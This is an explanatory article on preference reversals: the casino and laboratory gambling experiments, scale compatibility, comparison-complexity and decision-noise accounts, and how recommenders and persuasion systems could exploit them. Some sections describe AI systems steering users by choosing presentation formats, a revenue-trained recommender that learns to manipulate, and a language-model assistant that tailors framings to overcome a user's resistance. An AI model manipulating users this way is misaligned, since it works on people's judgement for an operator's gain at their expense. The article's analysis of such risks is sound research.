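# How AI recommender and persuasion systems could exploit inconsistent human preferences

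## What a preference reversal is and what it means to exploit one

A person shows a preference reversal when they rank one option above another if asked one way and below it if asked another way, although neither option has changed. Psychologists first demonstrated this in 1971, in experiments with gambles, and researchers still disagree about what it means. Recommender systems are software that selects and orders what people see on shopping, video and news sites, while persuasion systems produce messages meant to change what someone believes or does. Both control how a choice is presented to users, so an operator could favour whichever presentation leads users to the option it wants them to choose.

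One pair of bets shows how the pattern works. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered it to players on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), gives the odds. With the casino's 25-cent chips turned into dollars, they were:

- P-bet: 11 chances in 12 of winning $3, and 1 chance in 12 of losing $6.
- $-bet: 2 chances in 12 of winning $19.75, and 10 chances in 12 of losing $1.25.

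Each bet is worth $2.25 on average. The P-bet nearly always pays a little, while the $-bet usually loses a little and sometimes pays a lot. Suppose a player, Ana, has to pick one to play, and she picks the P-bet. The experimenter then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, and she answers $2 for the P-bet and $4 for the $-bet, so her prices rank the bets in the opposite order from her choice. In the earliest experiments, reported in Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), people also chose between pairs of bets first and later bid for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the P-bet often bid more for the $-bet.

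A preference here is a ranking of options. Researchers and companies don't observe it directly but infer it from a response, such as a choice between two options, a price, a rating, a ranking, or a click. The kind of response they use is called the elicitation format. Ana's price is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount she says is worth as much to her as the gamble.

Standard economic theory assumes procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking about the same options yield the same ranking. (A related assumption, description invariance, is that rewording the options doesn't change the ranking.) Slovic compares procedure invariance to weighing two objects. The same one is heavier whether you use a pan balance to compare them or a sliding scale to weigh each alone. For gambles, the assumption is that a person prefers a bet to a sum of money exactly when her certainty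 equivalent for the bet is higher than that sum. Ana values the P-bet at two dollars and the $-bet at four, but she prefers the P-bet. If procedure invariance holds, chaining these preferences together implies that she should prefer two dollars to four. That is absurd, so either her preferences are circular or procedure invariance is false, or both.

For a group, the format gap measures how far two formats disagree. It is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of people who favour an option in each format. In the casino, players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% of them put the higher price on the $-bet, so the gap was roughly 38 points. People who switch in opposite directions cancel out, so a gap of zero can hide many individual reversals. A gap also does not always mean that the group's preference reversed. If 60% favour an option in one format and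 80% in the other, the majority favours it in both.

### Constructed or badly measured

Researchers disagree about whether Ana has any preference between the bets before someone asks. Slovic thinks people often have none and build a ranking on the spot, using whatever method the question prompts, such as starting from a prominent number and adjusting it, or going by the attribute that seems most important. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Constructed preferences are like the third umpire's pitches. Lichtenstein and Slovic's 2006 collection, also called *The Construction of Preference*, extends the case over three decades of research. Slovic limits the claim to options that are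 important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it doesn't imply that people are unsure whether they like coffee.

The rival view is that Ana has a stable ranking and the experiment measures it badly, so her reversal doesn't show that she lacks one. Answers also vary at random. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) found that group totals from earlier experiments seldom rule out stable preferences once the analysis allows for this noise, although the paper's stricter tests, which link each person's choices and prices, often do. Some economists who hold this view also trust one format over the others, and the paper cites one group that treats direct choice as the gold standard. Slovic rejects that step because saying someone "overprices" the $-bet records a disagreement between price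 and choice without settling which is the true preference.

The dispute affects what counts as exploitation. If Ana has a stable ranking, an operator who picks the misleading format moves her away from something she already wanted, and better measurement could in principle show how far. If she constructs her ranking when asked, there was no earlier preference to override, so any complaint must be about who shapes the construction and for whose benefit. Slovic reports a similar argument about medicine from the philosopher MacLean, who said that a physician who informs a patient and frames the options is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without domination. The physician can't avoid framing, because any description of an operation frames it, but one could still object if she chose the frame based on her fee.

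### What a recommender and a persuasion system control

A recommender determines which few items, out of thousands, a user sees. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) treats the arrangement of those items as separate from the algorithm, because the same recommendations can appear in pairs or all together. The interface also shapes how the user responds, though few users would notice. Users make a choice with a "buy" button, give a rating with a row of stars, and need do nothing with an autoplaying video unless they want to stop it. The platform then records only some of these responses. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that commercial recommenders work mainly from past behaviour, and that developers have widely dropped ratings because they predict behaviour less well. What remains is largely engagement, meaning clicks, watch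 time, session length and similar behaviour that a platform records and often optimises for.

Behavioural scientists call the way a designer presents options "choice architecture", and *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) counts recommenders as a form of it. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) adds that framing, salience and ranking position all change what users do, so choosing a ranking criterion is never a purely technical decision. Both papers are about guiding shoppers to greener products, but the same methods would work equally well for less benign purposes.

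A persuasion system has these controls too, but uses them through language. A shopping assistant built on a language model can mention one product or two, and can describe two products together or several messages apart. It can ask the customer which she prefers or what each is worth to her, and treat either answer as her decision. It may also tailor the question to her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model with a detailed picture of a user's biases could find the framings most likely to overcome that user's resistance. The warning concerns framing in general, not preference reversals specifically.

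### When steering counts as exploitation

Steering means moving a user's choices toward a target set by the system or its operator. Suppose a gambling site earns more when customers play the $-bet. It could show both bets side by side, each with a "play" button, and Ana would take the P-bet. Or it could ask her to price each bet and then enter her in the one she prices higher, which would be the $-bet. Both screens show the same odds and prizes. If the site uses the pricing screen because that screen sells more $-bets, it exploits her inconsistency to steer her, since it picks the format that favours its target when an equally informative one would have led her to choose the P-bet. This site is hypothetical. Experiments have measured the inconsistency in people, but it is an inference that a system could profit from it in this way.

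"Equally informative" means that both formats give the user the same facts about the same options. This condition separates exploitation from giving new information. If Ana had not known that the $-bet loses ten times in twelve, and changed her mind when the site told her, she would have responded to a reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies manipulation by language models, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities in how people judge. The condition also separates exploitation from lying. A fact-checker could catch a site that deceived Ana by overstating the odds of the $-bet, but would find nothing false on the pricing screen.

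Changing a person's tastes over time also differs from exploiting an inconsistency. A site might feed Ana small wins for months until she had become fond of long shots, and she would then take the $-bet on either screen. If the site were only exploiting an inconsistency, her ranking would flip back as soon as the format did, so switching the format is a practical way to tell the two apart. Taste change is not always objectionable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing it altogether, because users often consent to it, as people do when they hope a music service will broaden their taste. Exploiting an inconsistency can also lead to taste change. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour shapes preference as well as the reverse, so a customer whom a site has steered into enough $-bets may come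 to like them.

A system can exploit inconsistent preferences without a designer having planned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing notions of manipulation by four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, meaning that the influence would raise its reward in training; whether it acts with intent; whether the influence is covert; and whether it does harm. In the paper's example, a recommender trained to maximise watch time could learn to draw viewers into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have already spent hours on. Similarly, a system trained on revenue could settle on the pricing screen because that screen earned more. Exploiting inconsistency requires a target and a format that serves it, but not human intent or proven harm. It therefore includes benevolent cases,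 and whether a given case is objectionable is a separate question from whether it is exploitation. One benevolent case is a green default on a shopping site that buyers would not have picked from a plain list.

### The standard of comparison

The definition depends on what the user would have chosen "otherwise", but no format for presenting options is neutral, so steering can't be defined as any departure from a neutral format. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that even showing options side by side is unreliable, although it gives people more to go on. One of his examples, which Conversable Economist's post of the same title (2018) reproduces, concerns two CD changers. One holds 5 discs and has a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%; the other holds 20 discs and has a distortion of 0.01%. People who saw each machine alone would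 pay more for the one that holds 20, while people who saw both would pay more for the one with less distortion, although most of them could not have said whether they would ever hear the difference. Sunstein concludes that sellers can manipulate buyers whether options are shown separately or together, though by different means.

Carroll and colleagues face a related problem in defining harm. Harm implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the user's initial state is a poor benchmark because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers instead estimate how a user would have developed with no recommender at all. That works for tastes but not for question formats, because every question has to be asked in some format. Three other standards are available for comparing formats.

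One is the user's own judgement after seeing both formats. The site shows Ana that she chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and asks which answer she stands by. This is appealing because it leaves the decision to her. But the question is itself a choice between two options, so it may tilt her toward the P-bet for the same reason the first choice did. Sunstein thinks a fuller "global" evaluation would be much better than either mode in the right circumstances, but is often not feasible. Another problem is that accounts of what people "really" want tend to imagine them calm, informed and unhurried. Franklin and colleagues point out that this assumes a preference about preferences that not everyone shares, since some people feel they know their own minds best in the heat of the moment.

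Later regret is an unreliable standard, although it is easy to ask about and seems close to welfare. The $-bet loses ten times in twelve and the P-bet only once, so interviews afterwards would probably find far more regret over the $-bet, even among players who had good reason to take it. A lack of regret also proves little. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's case of Mary, whose health insurance enrols her by default in a cheap plan with limited cover. She prefers that plan and has no interest in switching. If she would have been equally content with an expensive plan under a different default, her contentment doesn't show which default served her better.

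The remaining standard is a randomly assigned format. The site shows each screen to a random half of its users and takes the overall result as its baseline. With the casino's figures, about 50% would end up with the $-bet on the choice screen and about 88% on the pricing screen, for a baseline of 69%. A site that always used the pricing screen would exceed that baseline by 19 percentage points, a shift that favors its own revenue. This calculation does not require knowing what users truly prefer, so it works whether preferences are constructed or stable. The baseline does depend on which formats are included, and 69% is no more correct than any other share. Its only advantage is that the operator's interest played no part in producing it. It also describes a population, so it cannot be used to judge Ana's individual case.

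Random assignment is the most useful of the three for detecting steering, because a tester can carry it out without settling the philosophical questions. However, it cannot show that users object to being steered. Suppose most of the site's customers, shown both of their answers, stood by the $-bet. The site would still have moved them by 19 points toward its own target, which is exploitation by the random-format standard but not by the standard of the users' own considered judgement.

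## Choosing versus pricing: why the ranking flips and how often

Ana chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher. People can also reverse the other way, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher. Slovic and Lichtenstein expected mostly Ana's pattern, because their earlier work had shown that people choose between gambles based mainly on the chances but bid for them based mainly on the amounts of money. Ana's pattern is therefore called the predicted reversal, and the opposite pattern is called the unpredicted reversal.

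Reversals in opposite directions cancel out, so the format gap equals the share of predicted reversals minus the share of unpredicted ones. If 20% of a gambling site's customers reversed in each direction, the site would sell no more $-bets by asking everyone for prices instead of choices.

### From the laboratory to the casino

In the first of the 1971 experiments, 173 male undergraduates looked at pairs of imaginary bets and said which they would rather play. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $-bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. After roughly an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the $-bet in every pair where they had chosen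 the P-bet. Indifference doesn't explain these reversals, because the students had also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the P-bet choices they later contradicted averaged 3.10, against 3.06 for those they stuck to.

A second experiment asked 66 students for the highest price they would pay to play each bet. Predicted reversals were less common than in the first experiment, and unpredicted ones were more common. Sellers in the first experiment had asked an average of $3.56 more than a $-bet's expected value, whereas these buyers offered slightly less than that value. So the size of the gap depends on whether people are asked for a selling price or a buying price.

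The third experiment had only 14 students but was much more careful. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before each final answer, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier ones and urged him to reconsider. The students then played the bets for real money. To encourage honest selling prices, a roulette wheel generated a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. His price affected whether he sold, but not how much he received, so exaggerating could only make him turn down offers he would have been glad to accept.

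Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the procedure at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people completed 53 games with their own money. Seven of the players were dealers in the city. A professional dealer ran the game, which lasted between one and four hours. The pair of bets Ana saw was one of ten attractive pairs, and the table compares the results for these pairs with those of the laboratory experiments. Its two reversal rates are shares of the times someone chose the bet in question, while the format gap covers all responses.

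| Experiment | People | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% | 39 points |
| Laboratory, buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% | 14 points |
| Laboratory, selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% | 27 points |
| Casino, selling prices, real bets | 44 | 81% | 10% | 33 points |

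The casino players also faced ten unattractive pairs, made by swapping the wins and losses of the attractive ones. The $-bet in these pairs carried a large possible loss, and the researchers expected players to price it too low. When players had chosen the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher 76% of the time, while the opposite switch occurred 20% of the time. This pattern would rule out two other explanations of the main result, that players inflate their prices to bargain or to keep the bets and enjoy playing them. Either habit would have raised the price of the unattractive $-bets too.

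But the result for unattractive bets is weaker than it looks. Lichtenstein and Slovic excluded 182 of the 530 pairs of prices because the player had treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid, which they thought involved a different mental process. In 134 of those pairs, the player thought the $-bet was worth having and so priced it above the P-bet, against the researchers' prediction. They excluded only 46 of the 530 attractive pairs, so the result for attractive bets is safer.

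### Could careless answers produce the pattern?

Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in 1971 with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, *r* the chance that they answer wrongly when choosing, and *s* the chance that they answer wrongly when pricing. A predicted reversal can then come about in two ways. Someone who prefers the P-bet may slip when pricing, or someone who prefers the $-bet may slip when choosing, so its probability is

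*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*).

Similar expressions cover the other three combinations of choice and price. Solving them together gives a value for *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25 if *p* is a probability. The three laboratory experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32, so no error rates could fit the data exactly. The model comes closest at *p* = 0.5, where it predicts that the two types of reversal, predicted and unpredicted, are equally common. In the first experiment, predicted reversals made up 42.5% of all responses and unpredicted reversals made up 3.1%.

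The asymmetry therefore shows that something makes choices and prices rank the bets differently, but noise could still play a part. The model assumes that people are equally likely to make an error whichever bet they prefer, so the test can't rule out errors that fall mostly on the price of the $-bet. More flexible models of noise, such as the one O'Donoghue and colleagues use, can fit much more of the evidence.

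The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" and reported them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). One test compared people whose answers affected how much they were paid with people who received a fixed fee. If reversals came from not bothering to think, the money should have reduced them. It didn't, and reversals even seemed to become more frequent. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals also persisted under the experiments' other changes of method. Grether and Plott conceded that the data, taken at face value, suggest that people are not optimising anything even in very simple choices.

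It is less certain that money strengthened the effect, because the usual reversal rate counts only people who chose the P-bet. If 50 of 100 people choose it and 30 of them reverse, the rate is 60%. If real stakes lead 10 of the other 20 to choose the $-bet instead, the rate rises to 75% (30 of 40), although the same 30 people reverse. The safer conclusion is that paying people does not eliminate reversals.

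### How common reversals are

The broadest collection of results is Lu's meta-analysis, *Magnitude effects in preference reversals* (2026). O'Donoghue and colleagues drew on it for their own dataset and found 462 experiments, from 54 studies, that let them compare the share of people who chose a bet with the share who valued it more highly. Lu also lists studies that give only the rates of the two kinds of reversal, which aren't enough to calculate a format gap. A research assistant checked the 54 original studies and found that the figures matched in 33 and differed in 9, so the rate for a particular experiment is best taken from the original study.

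The reversal rate depends so much on the bets that no single figure summarises these experiments. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (2012) reports rates over 50% for some pairs that researchers had designed to produce reversals. Slovic and Lichtenstein's second experiment used 49 widely varying pairs, and the pair that produced the most predicted reversals did so in 40 of the 66 students. In that pair, the $-bet had a much larger prize than the P-bet ($9.20 against $1.10) and a much larger loss ($2 against 10 cents). Two products on a shopping page will seldom differ so neatly, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to ordinary shopping. However, a system that selects which options people compare could look for the pairs that produce the most reversals. This is an inference that these experiments did not test.

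Most of the stakes were modest. Casino players could have made each chip worth $1 or $5, but nobody did, and in 32 of the 53 games a chip was worth 5 cents. Even so, one player finished $83.50 ahead and another lost $82.75, which were substantial sums in the early 1970s. *Does size matter?* (2019) gives a reason to expect different reversal rates at higher stakes, since people may be more averse to risk when the outcomes are larger. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because greater caution would lead more people to choose the P-bet, creating more opportunities for a predicted reversal, but would also lower the price they put on the $-bet. Evidence from small gambles is therefore an uncertain guide to decisions about a mortgage or a pension.

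### Money prices and the pull of the prize

The oldest explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and adjusting it downward for everything else. The chances are harder to convert into dollars, so the adjustment is usually too small. Ana's P-bet pays $3, so she needs to subtract only $0.75 to reach its average value of $2.25. Her $-bet pays $19.75. She subtracts nearly $16, which feels like a lot, but still prices the bet at $4. When she chooses between the two bets, she can compare chance with chance and prize with prize, and she has no obvious number to start from.

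Lichtenstein and Slovic generalised this in the casino paper, proposing that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. This idea is now known as scale compatibility. They suggested that a used-car buyer deciding what to offer might give too much weight to the asking price and too little to the car's condition and mileage, and that juries awarding damages might rely on the sum the plaintiff requested.

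The 1971 experiments support the idea. Across the 49 pairs of bets, the larger the $-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more students bid higher for the $-bet (a correlation of 0.55). The same ratio had practically no correlation with how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the P-bet did. The difference in losses had no comparable effect on bids. So students relied on different facts about the same bets when choosing and when bidding. One student defended his price for a $-bet by pointing out that he had bid less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted that he had been thinking only about the points.

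Scale compatibility explains prices better than choices. To help explain choices, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath later proposed the prominence effect: people choosing between options favour the one that is better on the most important attribute. For example, most people choosing between two road-safety programmes for a government favour the one that saves more lives, but they give money more weight when asked what cost would make the two equally good. People need a reason for their choice, and "it saves more lives" is a good one. Similarly, a student in the 1971 experiments explained his choice of P-bets by saying that they were "more sure to produce some points".

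Prominence is harder to test with gambles because it isn't obvious which attribute is most important. The chance of winning is the natural candidate, but the students' choices also varied with the size of the possible loss. Unless researchers name the prominent attribute in advance, they can make the hypothesis fit almost any choice.

Preference reversals also occur with delayed payments, which involve no odds, so they can't be explained only by how people handle probabilities. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), 98 people considered a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They chose the smaller, sooner sum 74% of the time but bid more for it only 31% of the time, a gap of about 43 points. When the sums were losses, people chose the smaller, sooner loss only 25% of the time, preferring to postpone a larger one, yet their bids treated the smaller loss as the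 better option 62% of the time. In both cases, bids tended to favor the better amount and choices the better timing, as scale compatibility predicts.

### Where people look

If prices depend more on payoffs, the reason may be that people look at payoffs more when they set a price. The 2012 study tracked people's eye movements and found that the task changed how they divided their attention between probabilities and amounts. This fits scale compatibility well but doesn't settle cause and effect. Looking at the prize might lead people to overweight it, or they might look at it because they have already decided to start from it.

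*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* (2024) is evidence against the idea that people misprice the $-bet because they see it alone. A student in 1971 gave that explanation, saying his assessment had changed because the bet "wasn't being compared with something". If he was right, making the two bets easier to compare during pricing should have reduced reversals. Perhaps people setting a price hardly look at the other bet even when they can see it. The result suggests that an interface can't remove this inconsistency just by making the other option easy to see while it asks for a price.

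### Hard comparisons and the middle of the list

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a different account. In their model people have stable preferences but struggle to compare options that involve large trade-offs. For gambles, the ease of comparing *x* and *y* rises with the ratio

|EU(*x*) − EU(*y*)| / *d*(*x*, *y*).

EU is expected utility, the average value of a gamble's outcomes to the person, so the top of the ratio is the net difference in value between the two gambles. The distance *d* adds up the sizes of one gamble's advantages and disadvantages relative to the other, so they don't cancel. If one gamble is at least as good in every respect, the ratio is 1 and the comparison is easy. If large advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel in the net difference, the ratio is close to 0.

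Two of the bets in their experiment show the difference. The P-bet is a 94% chance of $4.75 and the $-bet is a 19% chance of $23.50, so each is worth about $4.47 on average. Compared with a certain $4, and counting every dollar equally, the P-bet pays 75 cents more in 94% of cases and $4 less in the other 6%. Its average advantage is therefore 70.5 cents and its average disadvantage 24 cents. The difference between these is 46.5 cents and their sum is 94.5 cents, which gives a ratio of 0.49. For the $-bet, the average advantage is about $3.71 and the average disadvantage $3.24. The difference is again 46.5 cents, but the sum is about $6.95, so the ratio is only 0.07. This lower ratio means the $-bet is much harder to weigh against a certain amount of money, even though both bets are worth the same on average.

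This matters because researchers often measure a certainty equivalent with a price list. The list is a column of sure amounts, and for each one the person says whether they would rather have the money or the bet. The row at which they switch gives the price. Someone who knows that $10 is better than $9, but has no idea where the bet belongs on the list, will on average switch near the middle. If the list runs from zero to the top prize, its middle is $11.75 for the $-bet and about $2.38 for the P-bet. The $-bet's price therefore rises well above $4.47, while the P-bet's falls slightly or stays the same. A direct choice between the two bets involves no list, so people in the model still make mistakes but choose the better option more often than not.

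The model also implies that changing the units should undo the reversal. Suppose people value each bet by stating a probability equivalent, the chance of winning $24 that they would find equally good. The $-bet already resembles a small chance of $24, so it becomes easy to value. The P-bet is now hard to value, and its valuation moves up toward the middle of a list that runs as high as 94%.

Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, using three low-risk and three high-risk gambles, each at two sizes. Everyone made 16 direct choices and was randomly assigned to value the gambles in either money or probabilities. Choices clearly favoured the low-risk gambles, but average certainty equivalents (the money valuations) favoured the high-risk ones, which is the classic reversal. Average probability equivalents favoured the low-risk gambles, as the choices did, so the reversal disappeared at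 the group level.

A parallel experiment with 152 people used delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. People tended to choose the earlier payment but put a higher present value on the later one. When they instead stated a time equivalent for each payment, meaning the delay at which $27.50 would be just as good, they also tended to value the earlier payment more.

Participants' reported uncertainty partly supports the proposed mechanism. They reported 56% more uncertainty about high-risk gambles than low-risk ones when valuing them in money, and 16% less when valuing them in probabilities. For delayed payments valued in money, the difference was only 10% and could easily have been due to chance. Among people who valued gambles in money, those with above-average uncertainty reversed their preferences about 16 percentage points more often, but this estimate is rough because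 there were so few participants.

Scale compatibility makes the same prediction about units, since answering in probabilities should draw attention to probabilities and so favour the P-bet. The disappearing reversal is therefore consistent with both theories. A further experiment with 302 people does more to separate them. When people stated values in money, they valued small chances of a prize above the average payout and large chances below it. If they had started from the prize and adjusted too little, both values would have been too high, unless something else, such as dislike of risk, lowered the values of the large chances. A pull toward the middle explains both errors, and also why they ran the other way when people stated probability equivalents.

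Shubatt and Yang's account does not directly cover the older evidence. The casino players had no price list and simply named a number. To apply the model to them, we have to assume that people imagine a range running up to the top prize and settle on a number within it. That is not very different from starting at the prize and adjusting down, so the two explanations may describe much the same process in many cases.

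The model also doesn't establish whether direct choice reveals what people truly want. It treats choices between two options as noisy but unbiased because it assumes that people start with no leaning toward either option, which the prominence explanation contradicts. In the experiments, choices and probability equivalents agree about which gambles the group favours, but this doesn't rule out bias, because both formats could lean toward the safer gamble.

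### Practice, memory and being shown the contradiction

Repetition alone does little to reduce reversals. The 14 students in the third 1971 experiment answered everything three times, with reminders, and still made the predicted reversal in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the P-bet. The Las Vegas players included casino dealers, who work with odds. But certain kinds of experience do help. Collins and James credit Cox and Grether (1996) with reducing the incidence of reversals, and in some experiments that combined repetition with feedback, predicted and unpredicted reversals became about equally common. People in those experiments still contradicted themselves, but switching between choosing and pricing no longer shifted the group as a whole toward one bet.

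Practice could work by teaching people what they like or how it feels to face a 19% chance. People may also remember their earlier answer and try to match it. This is easier in the laboratory, where the formats often follow one another within about an hour, than for a customer who rates a product in March, buys in June and has probably forgotten the rating. Laboratory rates may therefore understate how often preferences reverse elsewhere.

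Slovic and Lichtenstein also interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed, pointed out the inconsistency, and pressed them to change their answers. One student, whose interview they transcribed, had chosen the P-bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the $-bet and 400 for the P-bet. When students still refused to change their answers, the experimenter described a game that would exploit them. She sells the student the $-bet for 550 points, swaps it for the P-bet, which he says he prefers, and buys the P-bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points, owns neither bet, and by his own answers should be willing to start again. Six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the game. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt.

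Slovic and Lichtenstein did not think the students were necessarily irrational. They wrote that a person who uses rough methods of pricing saves effort and usually gets decent results, provided that the world is "not designed to take advantage of his approximation methods". That condition no longer holds when an operator selects the format for its own profit.

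## How much of the reversal is random error

A person asked the same question twice may give two different answers. Random variation of this kind around a stable preference is called decision noise. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe an experiment from 1951 in which people decided up to 14 times over several weeks whether to accept the same gambles. Each gamble had one chance in three of losing 5 cents and two chances in three of winning a small prize. One person never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, this person accepted 7% to 93% of the time, more often as the prize rose.

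Random error can make people's choices and valuations inconsistent even if their preferences don't change. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested a model in which everyone had the same chance of making an error, but it couldn't fit their data. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which people make more errors when they only slightly prefer one option, and either choosing or valuing may be noisier.

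### Same preferences, different noise

Suppose every customer of a gambling site prefers the $-bet to the P-bet by 1 unit. Each time a customer answers, a random error shifts that difference up or down. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 units when customers choose and 1 unit when they value the bets. A customer favours the P-bet, which is the safer option, only if the error exceeds 1 unit in its favour. The share who do so is

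Φ(*d*/*σ*),

where *d* is how much people prefer the safer option (here −1), *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. In choices this gives Φ(−1/4), or about 40%. In valuations it gives Φ(−1), or about 16%.

The format gap is therefore 24 points, although every customer has the same preference in both formats. If the two errors are independent, about 34% of customers choose the P-bet and value the $-bet higher, while about 10% do the opposite. Here, errors that favour neither bet produce the lopsided pattern seen in the classic experiments.

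The direction of the gap depends on which bet people prefer. If everyone preferred the P-bet by 1 unit instead, 60% would choose it and 84% would value it higher, so choices would look less cautious than valuations.

In both versions, noise moves the shares toward 50% but never past it. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove this for any one person whose noise is symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is equally likely in either direction. Such a person favours the option she prefers at least half the time in every format.

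Errors that average zero can still make people's prices regularly contradict their preferences. Suppose Ana values the P-bet 50 cents more than the $-bet. When she prices the bets, she overstates the $-bet by $1 nine times in ten and understates it by $9 the other time. Her errors average zero, yet she prices the $-bet higher 90% of the time. If errors like hers are allowed, any pair of results is compatible with stable preferences, so no experiment could show that preferences are unstable.

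### What group totals can rule out

Most experiments report only the share of a group that chose the safer option and the share that valued it higher. A group can break the 50% limit even if none of its members does. Suppose 60% of the site's customers prefer the P-bet, always choose it, and value it higher 55% of the time. The other 40% prefer the $-bet, but choose the P-bet 45% of the time and never value it higher. Overall, 78% choose the P-bet but only 33% value it higher, so the majority reverses without anyone's preference changing.

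How much disagreement between choices and valuations stable preferences allow therefore depends on the other assumptions. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared several sets of assumptions with two datasets. The first has 323 earlier experiments, 314 from Lu's meta-analysis and nine from studies that compared single choices with price lists. The second has 424 newer comparisons from two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, who asked the same people both to choose between options and to value them. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer comparisons, more people chose the safer option than valued it higher.

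The table shows how often the results conflicted with stable preferences by more than chance would explain. The second column shows how strict each set of assumptions is. It gives the smallest share of a group who could, under those assumptions, value the safer option higher if two-thirds of the group chose it.

| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Smallest share valuing the safer option higher | Earlier experiments rejected | Newer experiments rejected |
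|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is symmetric | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Noise is also unrelated to what people prefer | 33% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Preferences are also spread symmetrically around the average | 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is identical in both formats | 67% | 56% | 56% |

The last row is the test that earlier researchers used. It counts any difference between the two shares as evidence against stable preferences, which makes sense only if choosing and valuing are equally noisy. Under the assumptions in the row above, stable preferences require only that both shares fall on the same side of 50%, and most of the apparent evidence against them disappears.

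These tests are so permissive that they would miss many real shifts, so they don't show that 80% of the earlier experiments support stable preferences. The Las Vegas players chose the two bets about equally often, and about 12% of them priced the P-bet higher. Those totals are at the limit of what the third row allows, because they could come from players who all preferred the $-bet, priced the bets fairly reliably, and chose between them almost at random. It is hard to believe that people staking their own money chose that way, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

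### Linking each person's answers

The newer studies recorded each person's choices alongside their valuations, which allows stricter tests. The choices and valuations broadly agreed: 36.4% of people chose the safer option when it was a worse deal than the group's average valuation would justify, and 64.5% chose it when it was a better deal.

They disagreed about people whose own valuation made the two options almost equal. Someone whose valuation is far from the average has probably made an error, and their true preference is probably closer to the average. So when the safer option is a poor deal by the group's average valuation, fewer than half of these people should choose it, even though it is about as good by their own. But 55% of them chose it.

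To measure how average preferences shift between choices and valuations, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise both follow bell curves. They sorted the data into 84 groupings, each built around one valuation task and averaging 815 people, and estimated the average preference in each format. They rejected the hypothesis that the averages were equal in 77% or 82% of the groupings, depending on the statistical method. Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groupings and less in the other half.

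Within some types of problem, though, the reversals leaned in one direction. The last column below estimates how often people would choose the safer option when their own valuation and the group's average both rate the two options equally. If preferences were stable, the figure would be 50%. The ranges cover the estimates from the two statistical methods.

| Options compared | Format that tends to look more cautious | Chance of choosing the safer option |
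|---|---|---|
| A certain sum and a gamble with two outcomes | Choice | 62–63% |
| A certain sum and a gamble with three outcomes | Valuation | 37–42% |
| Two gambles with two outcomes each | Neither | 50–54% |

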